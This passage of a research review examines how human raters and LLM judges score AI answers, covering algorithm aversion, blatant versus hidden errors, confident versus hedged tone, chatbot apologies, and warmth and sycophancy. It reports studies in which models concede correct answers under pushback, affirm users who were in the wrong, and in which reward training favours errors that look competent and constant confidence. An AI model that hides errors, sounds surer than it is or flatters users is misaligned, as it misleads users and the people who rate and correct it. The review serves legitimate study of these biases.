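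The appreciation weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. National security professionals who make forecasts for a living also relied on the algorithm less than laypeople did, and were less accurate as a result. If expert raters are similarly confident in their own views, a developer that hires them for their knowledge may find them reluctant to accept correction from a machine.

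### What makes an error costly

The two sets of results conflict less than their names suggest. Logg and colleagues never told participants in the weight experiment how accurate the advice was, so nobody saw the algorithm make a mistake. They also point out that participants in the studies by Dietvorst and colleagues chose the formula more often than the human when they had seen no predictions. People seem to start with some trust in algorithms and lose it when they see errors. *Watch Me Improve* (Berger, Adam and colleagues, 2021) found this within one experiment. People relied equally on human and algorithmic advisers they didn't know, and a difference appeared only after they had become familiar with the advisers and seen them make mistakes.

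Even then, aversion doesn't always follow. In *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, Leffrang, Bösch and Müller had 87 people make a series of forecasts with help from a generally good adviser that sometimes gave bad advice. The results did not confirm the expected aversion, though an experiment this small could easily miss a moderate effect.

People's reactions to an error also depend on whether it is blatant, meaning that even people with little expertise confidently recognise it as a mistake. *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes*, by Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman, presented in 2026, used four experiments to compare blatant errors with others that were just as wrong but harder to spot. Blatant errors put people off more, both with a statistical model in an estimation task and with a language model in a reasoning task. A repeat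 of an influential earlier study suggested that blatant errors had contributed to the aversion there too.

In both of those tasks, participants avoided another person who had made a blatant error, much as they avoided the algorithm. Part of what looks like prejudice against machines may therefore be a reaction to mistakes that look stupid, whether a person or a machine makes them. The researchers' conference abstract gives the direction of these effects but not their size, so it is unclear how much of the apparent prejudice this reaction explains.

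The reaction makes sense as an inference about ability. People usually learn easy things before hard ones, so experts rarely make mistakes that a beginner would avoid, and such a mistake is strong evidence of low ability. The inference is less reliable for a language model, whose abilities may not build on one another in the same order. In another experiment, participants with more expertise were less put off by blatant errors. Perhaps they relied less on obvious mistakes because they could also judge the algorithm's other answers.

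People also make allowances for what they consider the normal way to do a job. In *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025) told 1,199 people about a college that screens applicants or a factory that tests loudspeakers. They described either a human or an algorithm as the conventional choice, meaning it had done the job for ten years, most of the industry used it and the system depended on it. Participants then learned that the human or the algorithm had failed a test, missing 16 of 30 unsuitable students or 12 of 30 faulty speakers. The table shows how many participants still recommended whichever had failed.

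| Task and conventional choice | Recommended the human who erred | Recommended the algorithm that erred |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions, human conventional | 55% | 11% |
| Admissions, algorithm conventional | 18% | 19% |
| Loudspeakers, human conventional | 48% | 6% |
| Loudspeakers, algorithm conventional | 7% | 31% |

An algorithm lost far more support than a person did for the same failure when it was described as new. Describing it as the norm removed this disadvantage in admissions and reversed it in the factory. Participants still rated the algorithm's mistake as more serious in every case, although the gap shrank by more than half. People's recommendations are therefore more flexible than their judgments of how serious an error is. As more people get used to asking chatbots first, they may become more willing to keep using one that makes mistakes, even if they still consider its mistakes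 worse than a person's.

People can also regain trust in a system that seems to learn. Berger and colleagues found that people relied on an erring algorithm as much as on an erring human once it had shown it could improve. Milczarski, Borkowska and colleagues (2025) report a similar result in *No Algorithm Aversion in Improving AI*. In their experiments with 905 people, participants had a weaker preference for humans over AI when both improved over time, in tattoo design as well as in law, logistics and sales.

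Real improvement is a good reason to trust a system more. But a chatbot can also seem to improve by thanking the user for a correction, apologising or promising to be more careful. A conversation doesn't normally change the model's parameters, so such a promise is little evidence of how the model will behave in the next one. A rater who sees the promise but not the later conversations may credit the model with learning that never happens.

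Most of these experiments compare a human with a machine, but raters usually compare two AI responses. A general suspicion of AI should count against both equally and not affect the choice. Findings matter for preference data if they concern something that can differ between two AI responses, such as how human each one seems or how easy its mistakes are to see.

### When the judge is a language model

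LLM judges, like other language models, learned from text written by people who often distrust algorithms. Bo, Mok and Anderson therefore ran versions of the aversion experiments on eight models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic (*Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, 2026). They first asked each model to rate trust in a human expert and in an algorithm, from 1 to 100, for 27 tasks ranging from recommending music to estimating air traffic. Every model rated the human expert higher on average, by 5 to 31 points depending on the model.

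In each trial of the second experiment, a model saw ten past predictions by a human expert, ten by an algorithm, and the actual outcomes. One predictor had been right 90% of the time and the other 50%, and the model had to bet $100 on which would do better next. The human had the better record in half the trials, so a model that followed the evidence would have bet on each equally often. Instead, the models favoured the algorithm, betting on it 70% of the time when the predictions were about students' performance. In 35 of the 48 combinations of model and task, the models were significantly better at picking the stronger predictor when it was the algorithm.

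The same models thus expressed more trust in humans but bet on algorithms. When the researchers called both predictors algorithms and named them A and B, neither name gave an advantage, so the labels "human" and "algorithm" probably caused the preference. The models also gave an "LLM agent" lower trust ratings than a plain "algorithm", and an "expert algorithm" higher ones, even though the word "expert" came with no evidence of competence.

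These models date from 2024, and newer ones behave differently. In January 2026 the researchers repeated the work with six models from the GPT-5, Llama 4 and Claude 4.5 families. The average gap in stated trust had almost closed, and the bets mostly followed the track records, with only a borderline lean toward algorithms. A developer can't assume that an LLM judge shares human biases or has the same biases as its predecessor. The bets also don't show how an LLM judge treats blatant errors, because each past prediction was simply right or wrong. The errors that are obvious to people may not be the easiest for a language model to detect.

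### Two further predictions

No experiment described so far tested how ratings of chatbot answers are affected by person-like wording or by how visible an error is. The two predictions below are therefore inferences, like the first three.

Prediction 4 is that person-like wording makes raters judge a response more by the intentions behind it and less by its outcome. A rater who learns that the advice about grapefruit juice was wrong should forgive it more easily if it seemed to come from someone who meant well. The experiment with Alice suggests that the type of wording matters. "I checked this against your other tablets first" suggests planning, and should make raters more lenient than "I'd hate for you to worry", which suggests feeling. The second sentence may still make the chatbot seem more benevolent, as the survey of Reddit users hints.

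Person-like wording could also make raters harsher on a chatbot they suspect of flattering the user on purpose. The equations from the Alice experiment predict that a harmful act that looks deliberate, with harm and intention both at 0.8, seems worse from a high-agency machine (0.75) than from a low-agency one (0.68).

To test the prediction, researchers could write the same wrong advice in a personal and an impersonal voice, tell raters that it is wrong, and ask them how harmful, how intentional and how bad the advice was. If harm ratings affect badness ratings equally in both versions, the prediction fails. It might also fail because most chatbots already sound so much like people that a slightly more or less personal voice makes no difference.

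Prediction 5 is that a blatant error lowers a response's rating more than an equally wrong statement that is hard to spot. The evidence on this is more directly relevant, since one of the 2026 experiments used a language model. But that experiment measured whether people would rely on the model afterwards, not how they rated a single answer.

A calculation shows how this would affect a reward model. Suppose that 90% of raters notice a blatant error and 20% notice a hidden one, and that each flawed response is compared with a correct one. Raters who notice the error choose the correct response, and the rest choose at random. The response with the blatant error then wins 5% of its comparisons, and the one with the hidden error wins 40%. A Bradley–Terry reward model would therefore score the hidden error about 2.5 points above the blatant one, although both answers are equally wrong. At an optimisation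 strength of β = 1, training would multiply the odds of the hidden error relative to the blatant one by about 13.

Correct answers would still score highest, so training would favour them wherever the policy can produce them. But on questions the policy cannot answer correctly, the ratings would reward errors that look like competent work, with consistent figures, the right vocabulary and no slip that a layperson would catch. These are also the errors that a later reviewer is most likely to miss.

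This result may occur because raters miss the hidden error, or because they see both errors and penalize the blatant one more for making the author look incompetent. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by giving raters the correct answer before they choose. If raters still penalize the blatant error more, they are judging the author's ability as well as the answer.

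## Confidence and humility: tone, hedges and apologies

Someone who has never made sloe gin compares two answers about how to make it. One gives a recipe with exact quantities. The other begins, "I don't know much about making sloe gin", and offers to explain ordinary gin instead. The reader can tell immediately which author sounds more confident, but would struggle to judge whether half a cup of sloes is the right amount.

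### Errors in a confident voice

Both answers come from an early experiment on tone. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, had five language models write how-to guides, product descriptions and news summaries. Hidden instructions varied how assertive the answers were, meaning how confidently the models stated their claims, true or not. One instruction told the model to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", and another to respond in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain way". Two more varied the complexity of the language, and some answers had no added instruction.

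Three separate groups of paid raters judged the 1,500 answers. One scored overall quality from 1 to 5, one marked errors, and one judged tone and complexity. The researchers also checked 300 answers for each type of error. The table compares how often the raters and the researchers found a factual error, leaving out refusals.

| Hidden instruction | Answers raters marked as factually wrong | Answers the researchers marked | Raters' rate as a share of the researchers' |
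|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Assertive and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

Raters marked the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most, so raters missed a larger share of the errors there than in the other answers. They had instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but at 60 pence for each pair of answers they had little reason to look for long.

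The last column only approximates a detection rate, because raters and researchers may have marked different answers. The researchers' figures are also based on at most about 60 answers per instruction, so the true error rates of cautious and assertive answers may differ less than the measured rates do. Complex language did not noticeably change how many factual errors raters marked.

Assertive answers also tended to get higher quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68 (0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one). This doesn't show that the tone caused the scores. The cautious instruction made many answers worse. Refusals rose from 3.5% to 24%, and an offer to explain ordinary gin doesn't help someone who has sloes to use. Good answers may also strike people as more assertive because they are good. The wording of the task makes this more likely, because the tone raters answered the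 question "How assertive and persuasive is the response?" under the heading "Persuasiveness", and good answers tend to persuade.

Comparing raters' judgments with the researchers' own checks comes closer to showing that tone affects the errors raters see. Hosking and colleagues used instructions to set the tone of the answers, and their checks separate the errors an answer contained from those raters saw. But under these instructions, cautious answers were also often shorter and made fewer claims, which may have made them easier to check.

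### A penalty for doubt, no prize for emphasis

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found a preference against hedging in existing preference data, but no preference for emphatic phrases over plain statements. They searched four datasets for hedges, such as "I'm not sure", and for emphatic phrases, such as "I'm certain". Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected responses and 4.47% of chosen ones. Emphatic phrases were also slightly more common in rejected responses, at 2.95% against 2.72%. In direct comparisons, plain responses won 9% more often than emphatic ones. Hedged responses won 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than emphatic ones.

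These differences are small, and the paired responses also differed in other ways, so some hedged responses may have lost for reasons other than hedging. One of the four datasets is synthetic, so people may not have made all the choices in it.

The two studies are consistent if people hear a plain statement as a confident one. In another experiment by Zhou and colleagues, 25 people saw questions about obscure capital cities and only the opening words of an AI's answer. They chose to rely on the answer nearly 90% of the time when the opening was emphatic, and about as often when it was plain. When it contained a hedge, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time. People may trust plain answers too much. In an experiment described by UC Irvine (2025), 301 participants consistently overestimated how likely a model's ordinary answers were to be correct.

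Training therefore pushes models to remove expressions of doubt more than to add expressions of certainty. A developer who searched a model's answers for phrases like "without doubt" might find very few and wrongly conclude that raters had not made the model overconfident.

Zhou and colleagues also had a reward model trained on these datasets score the openings of answers to questions about capital cities. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the 5.89-point gap between plain and hedged openings means the plain one should win more than 99% of comparisons. The choices in the datasets leaned the same way by a few percentage points, which corresponds to a gap of at most about 0.2 points. The comparison is rough, because the reward model scored fragments such as "I think it's" with no answer attached. Newer reward models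 tested in *One Bias After Another* (2026) also give hedged answers lower scores.

A rater who knew nothing about a subject would do better to pick an emphatic answer than a hedged one. When Zhou and colleagues asked nine models from 2023 to express their certainty about questions with four options, 53% of the emphatic answers were right, compared with 32% of the hedged ones. But almost half of the emphatic answers were still wrong, and a general penalty for hedges also removes them from wrong answers, where readers most need a warning.

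A model's tone also doesn't closely match its own certainty. Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, compared how assertive people found a model's explanations with its internal certainty, an estimate of the probability that the model assigns to its answer. The two were only weakly related, and when internal certainty was low, the explanations sounded much surer than they should have.

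### Experiments that change only the tone

Hosking's instructions changed the content of answers as well as their style. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, avoided this by swapping individual words. Each of their 800 participants read an AI's reasoning about whether a situation, shown in a picture and a short text, was morally acceptable. The researchers randomly assigned a hedged ("might", "perhaps"), neutral ("likely") or confident ("definitely", "obvious") tone, and planted a flaw in most of the reasoning. Participants said whether they saw an error, whether they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system with similar judgments.

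The confident tone lowered the odds that a participant reported an error by about 39% compared with the neutral one. If half of readers report a flaw when the tone is neutral, about 38% would do so when it is confident. This supports Prediction 2, that displays of good character hide errors, at least for displays of confidence. The tone had no reliable effect on agreement or trust, so the results do not support the idea that people simply like a confident voice. However, 15.5% of participants reported an error even when the reasoning was sound, so a confident tone may partly make people less willing to report errors, whether or not the errors are real.

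The same experiment bears on Prediction 5, that raters penalize a blatant error more than a hidden one. Participants caught 69% of contradictions and 66% of invented details, but only 39% of omissions, where the reasoning skipped an important step. Their average trust, on a seven-point scale, was 3.23 for sound reasoning, 2.86 after an omission and 2.33 after a contradiction. Omissions, the hardest flaw to spot, reduced trust the least. But contradictions may also be more serious than omissions, and Park and colleagues didn't match the two for severity.

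Hedges can help people if they appear in the right places. In an experiment in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people accepted or rejected an AI partner's contributions turn by turn. When the researchers hedged only wrong contributions, acceptance of these fell from 59% to 34%. Acceptance of correct ones fell from 79% to 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers then placed hedges according to the AI's measured uncertainty, and 13 of 42 landed on correct contributions. Acceptance fell by about 16 percentage points for the hedged errors and 18 for correct contributions, though with so few cases neither fall was statistically reliable. A rater who has seen many hedges placed this way has some reason to dislike them.

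Even a useful hedge can make an answer less appealing. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) cites an experiment by Kim and colleagues on answers from an AI search engine. First-person hedges made people's own answers more accurate but lowered their confidence in the AI's answer and their willingness to act on it. If raters favor answers they feel confident in, they would rate the hedged version lower even though it left people better informed.

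A moderate hedge may do better. According to *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), Xu and colleagues found higher trust, satisfaction and task performance when a model expressed moderate uncertainty than when it expressed very little confidence or too much. This is compatible with the penalty for hedges in the preference data, because a search that counts every "I think" and "I'm not sure" as a hedge doesn't distinguish measured qualifications from helpless ones.

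Readers also respond to polish, which is easy to confuse with confidence. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), people read two texts about artificial sweeteners, one hedged and one assertive, in their original form and after language models had repeatedly passed them on. This made the hedged text more assertive and the assertive text even smoother. Trust rose by 0.74 points for the hedged text and 1.18 for the assertive one. Readers had found the confidence of the two originals about equally appropriate (3.72 for the hedged text and 3.65 for the assertive one), so assertiveness alone can't explain the gain.

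### When confidence costs the adviser

People often find out later whether a colleague's advice was good. Zhou and colleagues built this kind of feedback into a 50-round game about capital cities. In each round, an AI called Marvin offered an answer, and the player either relied on it or looked up the answer. Players gained a point for relying on a correct answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and scored nothing for looking it up. They learned the result each time.

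In one version, Marvin was always emphatic when right and hedged when wrong. After about 20 rounds, players relied on 99% of the emphatic answers and almost none of the hedged ones. In an overconfident version, five of the first 20 answers were emphatic and wrong. Players became warier, relying on 81% of emphatic answers in those rounds, compared with 94% in the accurate version, but they still relied on 73% of the confident errors. Although Marvin's tone was reliable for the remaining 30 rounds, players made the right decision in only 86% of them. They had also begun to rely more often on hedged answers, all of which were wrong.

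A third version had Marvin hedge on five correct answers instead. Players did worse at first, making the right decision 66% of the time, compared with 76% in the overconfident version. But they recovered completely once the tone became reliable, reaching 98%. In both versions, a wrong decision left players one point worse off than the right one, so the scoring doesn't explain why confident errors did more lasting damage. Perhaps losing a point feels worse than failing to gain one. Each group had only 25 players, and the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring fifth.

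Confident errors therefore harm an adviser only if people learn the result and deal with the same adviser again, and raters often do neither. Suppose a confident answer earns 1 point when it looks right and loses 1 point when the rater notices that it is wrong, while a hedged answer earns half a point either way. If raters notice every error, a model scores higher by hedging whenever its chance of being right is below 75%. If they notice only one error in five, a confident answer earns at least 0.6 points on average, more than a hedged one, even when it is certain to be wrong.

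With these payoffs, hedging can be worthwhile only if raters notice more than a quarter of errors. In the ordinary answers in Hosking's experiment, raters marked factual errors about a fifth as often as the researchers did. The point values are invented, but the problem doesn't depend on them. When errors are hard to see, a small dislike of hedges is enough to make constant confidence the best policy. Attempts to fix another bias can add to the pressure to sound confident. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) penalised long responses and produced a model that was more confident and less accurate.

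### Admitting limits

Humility can also mean acknowledging what one doesn't know, directing someone to a better source, or declining to answer. *Learning from AVA* (2026), about an AI system for policy and development research, describes epistemic humility as an intellectual virtue that rests on recognising one's fallibility and the limits of one's knowledge. To identify it in real conversations, *Who's in Charge?* (2026) counts replies in which an AI acknowledges uncertainty, encourages people to test a belief against reality, or recommends an expert (one of its examples is "I'd recommend checking with a doctor"). Like any hedge, such advice is informative only if the model doesn't attach it to every answer.

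Raters appear to dislike humility most when a model declines to answer. In an earlier part of their study, Hosking and colleagues had one group score the quality of 900 outputs and another mark ten types of error in them, then estimated how much each type lowered the quality score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, and much more than getting facts wrong or misrepresenting what was in the request.

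The raters had good reason to mark down a refusal when the model could have answered. But the same scoring rewards guessing when the model can't answer reliably, because everyone can see that a refusal hasn't helped and many raters won't notice that a guess is wrong. A reward model trained on these scores would score the guess higher.

*Learning from AVA* recommends that a system briefly explain why it is refusing and offer a next step. Asked about grapefruit and an unfamiliar drug, a chatbot could say that it has no reliable information on the combination and suggest checking the leaflet or asking a pharmacist. This recommendation draws on research into how people come to rely on automated systems, so it doesn't show that raters would score such a reply above a fluent guess. *Why Bother Me Again?* predicts that people with a strong need for a firm answer will prefer an assistant that hides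 its uncertainty.

### Apologies

An apology expresses humility about a known error. In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) asked 162 people to choose between apologies from a chatbot that had made one of three mistakes. It gave a woman named Alice the wrong time for a reservation, invented an academic reference for her, or suggested nursing and teaching when she had said she liked solving problems. In each case, Alice pointed out the mistake, and the chatbot apologised and corrected it.

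The correction was always the same, so only the apology varied. The rote version was "I'm sorry". The explanatory version added a cause, such as a failure to allow for the time zone. The empathic version used "I'm so sorry" and described how the error might affect Alice. Each participant compared every pair of apologies for every mistake.

Overall, participants preferred explanatory apologies, then empathic ones, then rote ones (a bare "I'm sorry"). The order was the same when the error was a wrong reservation time. When the error was biased career advice, participants preferred the empathic apology, and the explanatory one did no better than the rote one. For the invented reference, none of the differences was statistically reliable.

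Participants' reasons help explain the exception. About half of those who chose an explanatory apology said they valued the explanation, but 12% of those who rejected one saw it as an excuse or an attempt to shift blame. After the biased advice, the chatbot attributed its assumption to stereotypes in its training data, and some participants saw this as avoiding responsibility. Those who rejected empathic apologies most often complained that they included unnecessary information, and a few found them patronising or false. Most of those who chose the rote apology liked that it was short.

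Participants who saw less agency in chatbots, which here included the ability to understand feelings and tell right from wrong, were more likely to choose an empathic apology. About two thirds of participants' comments on whether chatbots resemble people stressed that chatbots lack qualities such as emotions or consciousness. People can therefore prefer person-like wording in a comparison even when they deny that there is a person behind it.

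What an apology should contain may depend on how human the agent seems. Ashktorab and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and Song, who found that human-like agents restored trust better when they blamed themselves for a mistake, while machine-like agents did so better when they blamed outside circumstances. In other research they cite, an apology made a robot more likable, while a plan to fix the error made it seem more capable. The apology and the plan thus seem to affect perceived communion and agency separately.

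Among people, an apology is more credible when it requires some sacrifice. A chatbot sacrifices nothing by apologising, and its apology may not predict what it does next. Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Apology to Action* with four models playing the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. They told two copies of a model how the previous round had ended, let each apologise, and then had them choose again.

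Someone who reads only a model's apology can't tell whether the model did anything wrong or whether it will cooperate afterwards. Claude Opus 4.8 apologised even when both players had cooperated. Mistral Large 3 apologised after its opponent had exploited it, then continued to defect even when the opponent cooperated. In a second experiment, models could pay compensation when they apologised. When one player had defected while the other cooperated, apologies with compensation from GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were followed by mutual cooperation, but those from Claude and Mistral were not.

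### Conceding a point

A model may be right to give way when a user objects to its answer, depending on how confident it was. Suppose that users object to 60% of wrong answers and 10% of correct ones. If a model was 60% confident in its answer, an objection should lower its confidence to 20%, and it should probably concede. If it was 95% confident, an objection should lower its confidence only to 76%, and it should keep its answer unless the user has offered a new reason.

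*It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) similarly measures how often models switch answers under pushback, relative to how uncertain they were beforehand. It also presents the same wrong suggestion neutrally, as the user's own opinion, and as the view of someone like an attending physician. A model can reasonably give a real physician's opinion more weight because it is some evidence. An ordinary user's insistence is much weaker evidence, and repeating it adds almost nothing.

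A rater who sees only "You're right, and I apologise for the confusion" can't tell a correct concession from a wrong one without knowing the answer. Suppose the patient with the grapefruit juice replies that a neighbour drinks it every day with the same tablets. The chatbot will seem open-minded if it withdraws its warning, and may seem stubborn if it repeats it. If the patient is also the rater, the wrong concession has the further advantage of agreeing with them.

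Raters therefore seem to reward humility about errors they already know of, and to penalise it when it alerts them to errors they would have missed. In the apology experiment, Alice had caught the mistake before the chatbot admitted it, and every apology included the correction. Raters penalise hedges and admissions of ignorance, which come earlier, when a warning could still change what someone does.

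Even the preference for explained apologies may be a preference for the information they contain. Ashktorab and colleagues didn't test a correction without an apology, so their results can't show how much saying "I'm sorry" affected ratings. Researchers could give raters the same correction and explanation with and without the admission of fault. They could also have a chatbot admit an error that nobody had noticed and see whether its rating rises or falls.

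## Warmth and agreement: what users approve of

A chatbot's response can have a warm tone, validate the user's feelings, or agree with the user's claim, and it can do any one of these without the others. Suppose a man says he stayed away from his brother's wedding because of an old quarrel, and that he feels awful but anyone would have done the same. "I'm glad you told me" is warm, "It makes sense that this hurts" validates his feelings, and "Anyone would have stayed away" agrees with his claim. "I'm glad you told me, and it makes sense that this hurts, but many people would have gone" is warm and validating, but it disagrees. "Staying away was a reasonable decision" agrees in a flat tone and ignores his feelings.

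Warmth and validation mainly suggest that the author cares. Agreement does more, because it affects what he believes and whether he calls his brother.

Agreement is sometimes hard to spot. If the man had written "I think I did something wrong", the response "You did what was right for you" would contradict him but still tell him what he hoped to hear. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, use the term social sycophancy for responses that affirm the user's actions or self-image, whether or not they agree with the user's literal claim.

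### Changing one thing at a time

In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) had 58 people, mostly of student age, chat with Google's Gemini 2.0 about biology, American history, healthy living or relationships. Hidden instructions independently set the chatbot's warmth and competence to minimal, medium or maximal, and each person chatted with all nine combinations. The table shows how much ratings on a seven-point scale changed when one quality went from minimal to maximal.

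| Rating | More warmth | More competence |
|---|---|---|
| Warm | +2.83 | +0.86 |
| Competent | +0.40 | +2.97 |
| Trusted | +0.60 | +2.31 |
| Useful | +0.53 | +3.02 |
| Frustrating | −0.74 | −2.16 |
| Human-like | +1.31 | no reliable effect |

Competence increased trust about four times as much as warmth did. But at the same competence setting, a warmer chatbot seemed somewhat more competent and more useful. This supports Prediction 1, that displays raise ratings when two responses are equally accurate, though nobody checked the accuracy of the answers. The instructions described warmth as including sincerity and trustworthiness, so they may have changed more than the tone.

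Nearly all the gain in trust came between minimal and medium warmth (0.54 points), and maximal warmth added only 0.06. People seem to mark down a cold chatbot more than they reward an especially warm one. Competence has a large effect in the table but may matter less in practice. Minimal competence is easy to notice, but a rater comparing two responses from one capable model may see no difference in competence. A small preference for warmth could then decide the choice.

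Another 57 people met chatbots that varied in two kinds of empathy. Trust rose by about half a point when the chatbot was set to show more understanding of the user's point of view. When it was set to respond as if it shared the user's feelings, people found it more human-like, but trust and usefulness did not reliably change.

In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2025) varied a chatbot's agreement and praise in conversations with 224 Americans about self-driving cars. The chatbot either adopted the participant's opinion or kept giving both sides, and it either praised the participant or stayed neutral. Participants felt less irritated and less inclined to look for flaws when it adopted their opinion. They rated the agreeing chatbot as more authentic than the balanced one when neither gave praise (4.09 versus 3.71 on a seven-point scale), but less authentic when both did (3.55 versus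 4.03).

People may read agreement as flattery when it comes with praise, but as independent judgment when the tone is neutral. The evidence is thin. The test for the reversal gives p = .033, and by the published standard errors, either gap alone could be due to chance. Participants also barely noticed the praise, rating the two tones 4.97 and 4.81 for how complimentary they were. If the pattern is real, removing compliments from a model's answers could make its agreement more convincing.

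### An accurate model that users liked less

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, set up four versions of one model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. They told the objective version to judge claims on their merits and keep its position unless the user offered a real reason to change it. They told the soft-sycophantic version to affirm the user first and raise concerns gently, and the hard-sycophantic version never to say that the user was wrong. The baseline version had no added instructions.

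They first tested the four versions on standard tests. In one, a simulated user repeatedly challenged the model's answers to factual questions and pressed it to give a wrong or different answer. The table shows percentages.

| Test | Objective | Baseline | Soft | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on knowledge questions without pressure | 53.0 | 54.3 | 53.6 | 53.6 |
| Correct after repeated challenges | 81.9 | 59.6 | 44.7 | 8.7 |
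| Validated the user | 50.1 | 78.4 | 94.3 | 94.3 |
| Accepted the user's framing of a problem | 20.3 | 50.5 | 58.8 | 71.6 |
| Cleared both sides of the same quarrel | 19.4 | 24.6 | 40.7 | 62.7 |

The first row shows that the instructions barely changed how well the model answered when nobody pushed back. The two accuracy rows use different sets of questions, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. The soft and hard versions validated users equally often, but when the model heard only one party's account of a quarrel at a time, the hard version was much more likely to tell each party that they were not at fault. Validation and agreement can therefore vary separately in a model, and a test of validation alone would have rated these two versions the same.

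Next, 200 Americans each discussed three policy proposals (stronger content moderation on social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics) with one of the versions. The objective version received the lowest ratings. On five-point scales, it averaged 3.66 for respecting the participant's viewpoint, compared with 4.47 for the hard-sycophantic version. With the topic and participants' initial opinions taken into account, its ratings were 0.7 to 0.8 points lower than those of the other three versions on respect and 0.5 to 0.6 points lower on satisfaction. Participants also trusted its information and reasoning about half a point less than the baseline's.

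In a second study, 198 people each wrote two emails, one to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones and one to a property manager about noisy neighbours. They then revised the emails with feedback from one version, which was not allowed to write any of the text. People who worked with the objective version added about 15 words on average, compared with 7 to 9 for the others. But an LLM judge that wasn't told which version had helped found no detectable difference in the quality of the final emails. All four groups improved by 0.24 to 0.34 points on a 0-to-5 scale. The 95% interval for the gap between the objective version and the baseline runs from −0.13 to +0.18, so a large advantage for either is unlikely, at least on such simple emails.

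Naveed and Fain call the mismatch an accuracy–approval gap. They add that it doesn't mean participants knowingly preferred wrong answers, and that their studies can't directly test whether users would. The accuracy figures come from factual questions and a simulated user, while the ratings come from conversations about policy, where no answer was correct. A participant who found the objective version tiresome when discussing plastics was therefore not rejecting a correct answer. By the definition used here, agreement on such a topic is sycophancy only if the user has made a mistake that calls for correction.

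The instructions also changed several things at once. The objective version had to push back directly, skip praise, keep its answers short and admit uncertainty, while the soft version had to minimise expressions of doubt. Raters dislike hedges, so some of the gap may be a penalty for admitting uncertainty rather than for disagreeing, and some may be a reaction to bluntness. Naveed and Fain say they can't separate the effect of agreement from that of tone.

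The objective version did not clearly change more minds either. With each version, participants changed their opinion rating in 36% to 39% of discussions. Their confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the objective version and 3.6% with the baseline, although the overall test across the four versions was borderline after correction for multiple comparisons. Losing some confidence may be a good result of an argument, but it is probably unpleasant.

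### Why more agreement earned nothing

Users did not rate either sycophantic version higher than the baseline. Both scored slightly lower on satisfaction, though the differences could be due to chance. If users simply enjoyed agreement, the hard-sycophantic version should have received the highest ratings.

One explanation is that the baseline's average satisfaction rating, 4.41 out of 5, left little room for a higher score. With about 50 people per version, the study could also have missed a small difference. Another explanation is that the baseline was already agreeable. On a set of survey questions, it sided with the user's stated view 71.7% of the time, compared with 54.8% for the objective version, where 50% would be neutral.

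A third possibility is that approval peaks and then falls. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (Yu and Rau, 2026) compared five levels of validation in responses to people who shared a problem. Trust and perceived competence rose with validation up to a point and then declined. This fits Sun and Wang's finding that praise combined with agreement seems insincere, and Kadambi's experiment, in which trust levelled off.

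If approval really levels off near the baseline, ratings like these would give a developer little reason to make the model more sycophantic, but they would penalise an attempt to make it as independent as the objective version. Earlier training on people's preferences may have put the baseline at that level, though Naveed and Fain didn't test this. If instead users still have a small preference for agreement, too weak for this study to detect, it could decide many comparisons between pairs of responses. Each participant in this study used only one version, so none chose between two.

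The result also doesn't show that extreme sycophancy is harmless. Participants rated the hard-sycophantic version about the same as the baseline, so their ratings didn't reveal that it had abandoned nearly all of its correct answers under pressure in the other test.

### Advice about personal conflicts

Advice about a quarrel can affect the user's next decision, which policy discussions rarely do. Cheng and colleagues studied this kind of advice, measuring both what people thought of the adviser and what they intended to do next. They first tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but on average the models affirmed the poster's actions in 51% of cases.

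In the main experiment, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with OpenAI's GPT-4o over eight turns. Half were assigned a version that endorsed their actions, and half a version that disapproved. Participants whose actions were endorsed felt more in the right, by about 1 point on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologise, try to improve the situation or change their own behaviour.

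They also rated the quality of the adviser's responses 0.46 points higher and their likelihood of using it again 0.61 points higher. Trust in its ability and trust in its integrity both rose by a little over 0.4. These effects are modest, but a reward model could still learn from the difference in quality ratings. If those ratings follow a bell curve, the published figures imply that a randomly chosen rating of the endorsing version would be higher than one of the other version about 59% of the time.

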